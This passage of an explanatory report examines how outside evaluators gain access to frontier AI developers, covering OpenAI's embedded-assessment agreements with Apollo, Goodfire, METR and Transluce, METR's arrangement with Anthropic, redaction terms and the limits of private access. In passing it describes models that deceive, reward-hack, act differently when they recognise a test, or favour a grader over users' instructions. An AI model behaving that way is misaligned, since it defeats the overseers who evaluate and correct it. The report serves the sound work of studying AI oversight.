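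They recommended that companies build a research interface with stable model versions, fine-tuning, token probabilities, better information about training, and families of related models. A family could include versions with different amounts of fine-tuning, so checkpoints saved after each training stage would qualify. The core recommendations don't include snapshots from within a training run. The interface would be for "sufficiently trusted researchers" on relevant projects, which leaves open who decides whom to trust.

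### From early checkpoints to embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has given selected outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said that assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. "Early" here means before release, and the response doesn't specify a training stage, so it doesn't show that assessors could compare o3 before and after preference tuning.

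The contracts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also classify as confidential everything the assessors write and any unreleased models, including "versions and snapshots thereof". Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain secret. A company could well argue that a training checkpoint is a trade secret.

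Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The July break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

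In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do this, after Anthropic made a similar promise. Ten days later OpenAI published its plans for outside assessment during development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors would ask, among other things, whether training methods reward deception or reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

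The first agreements followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, Goodfire (an interpretability company), and the nonprofits METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts. The table also includes METR's separate arrangement with Anthropic.

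| Assessor | People and time | What it may see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training runs | Goodfire will publish some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
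| METR at OpenAI | Staff for two planned assessments | Answers from relevant checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms on redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; transcripts from training | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
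| METR at Anthropic | Six people | "Employee-like" access | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions |

The agreements go beyond the finished assistant. METR can sample from checkpoints within a reinforcement learning run, which nobody outside OpenAI could do before with a run of that size. Sampling lets METR read a checkpoint's answers, but the quoted terms don't promise it the weights, so they don't establish that it could fine-tune a checkpoint or rerun part of the training, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2.

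OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive mentions checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and talks with staff, but not reward models or graders. However, Apollo plans to test the claim that "training did not incentivize subversion", which seems hard to do well without knowing which answers earned high scores. Source code and training data may include rubrics and test programs, and transcripts may include scores. With these, Apollo could check which behaviours OpenAI rewarded in the run. To find bad answers that would score highly but that the policy never wrote, Apollo would need to run the grader.

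Critics object that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many AI safety researchers agreed. Mowshowitz welcomes the fact that the agreements are voluntary and considers the four organisations good choices, but thinks OpenAI has retreated from its promise. He describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

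The terms are still better in one important way than those of 2025, which required an assessor to get written permission to publish. Apollo can now explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions. But it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before using what employees tell it, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

### METR's access at Anthropic

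Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company doesn't publish more. Some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Anthropic doesn't specifically apply the broad term "training information" to reward models or checkpoints. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

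EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. As described, their access is broader than under any of the OpenAI agreements, because it is based on what an employee can see rather than on a list for one project. But "employee-like" access may not include running Claude's reward models or opening its training checkpoints, since companies commonly restrict their most sensitive files to certain staff.

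METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Evaluators could disclose less earlier in the year, when METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models for that report, then approved which non-public information could appear in it. Readers of the November assessment at least know what kind of evidence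 is missing. They also know that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both METR and Anthropic with significant uncertainty. That makes its absence more serious, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

### What chosen assessors can and can't establish

Private access works best for checking a company's claims about its own model. Researchers can't use an open model such as Olmo to test a claim about OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions an earlier joint study with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Researchers who had only the finished model could have measured how strong the tendency was at the end, but not how it had grown. Private access may also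 let assessors find a fault while the company can still retrain the model before launch, which is too early for them to rely on anything published after launch.

Private access for researchers addresses most of the reasons for secrecy. A competitor can't copy a reward model that never leaves OpenAI's computers, and a vendor's ban on publishing its comparisons need not stop an approved assessor from reading them on site. Keeping the model on those computers also makes the risk of misuse small.

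Findings made through private access are hard to replicate. When Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards improved Qwen2.5, other teams repeated the experiments and published conflicting explanations, without needing Alibaba's permission. Yahia and colleagues likewise found that a released OLMo 2 base model didn't match its stated source, which Ai2 had evidently missed. If METR makes a mistake at Anthropic, or Apollo overlooks something at OpenAI, a sceptical researcher can't rerun the analysis and can only ask the company to let in a second team.

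Under its terms, Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results for that model. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will be able to read them. This helps prevent the company from hiding bad results, but it doesn't help scientists who want to know whether the findings are correct or apply to other models.

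Companies also influence which questions assessors ask. OpenAI's announced projects mainly concern deception, sabotage and monitoring, which are sensible safety priorities. None of them examines whose opinions a reward model scores highly, or why words for minority groups get low scores. Outsiders found those patterns in public reward models because they were free to try unusual tests, such as scoring every possible one-word answer. A team with six weeks and an agreed scope has much less freedom to run such tests.

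OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. This gives an evaluator that hopes to be invited back some reason to avoid conflict with the company, even if nobody pressures it. To limit this incentive, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will also publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, so that readers can judge whether a test is missing because Transluce overlooked it or because OpenAI refused it.

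Some of these limits could be eased without publishing any weights. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. An assessor could publish its exact prompts and scoring code, and the company could preserve the checkpoint and grader so that another team could run the same test a year later. For replication, that team's independence matters more than whether it can download the files, so a public body could choose the team, much as the European Commission can appoint experts under the AI Act. A research interface like the one Bucknall and Trager proposed would reach even more people if the company kept old versions available and didn't reserve access for researchers it liked.
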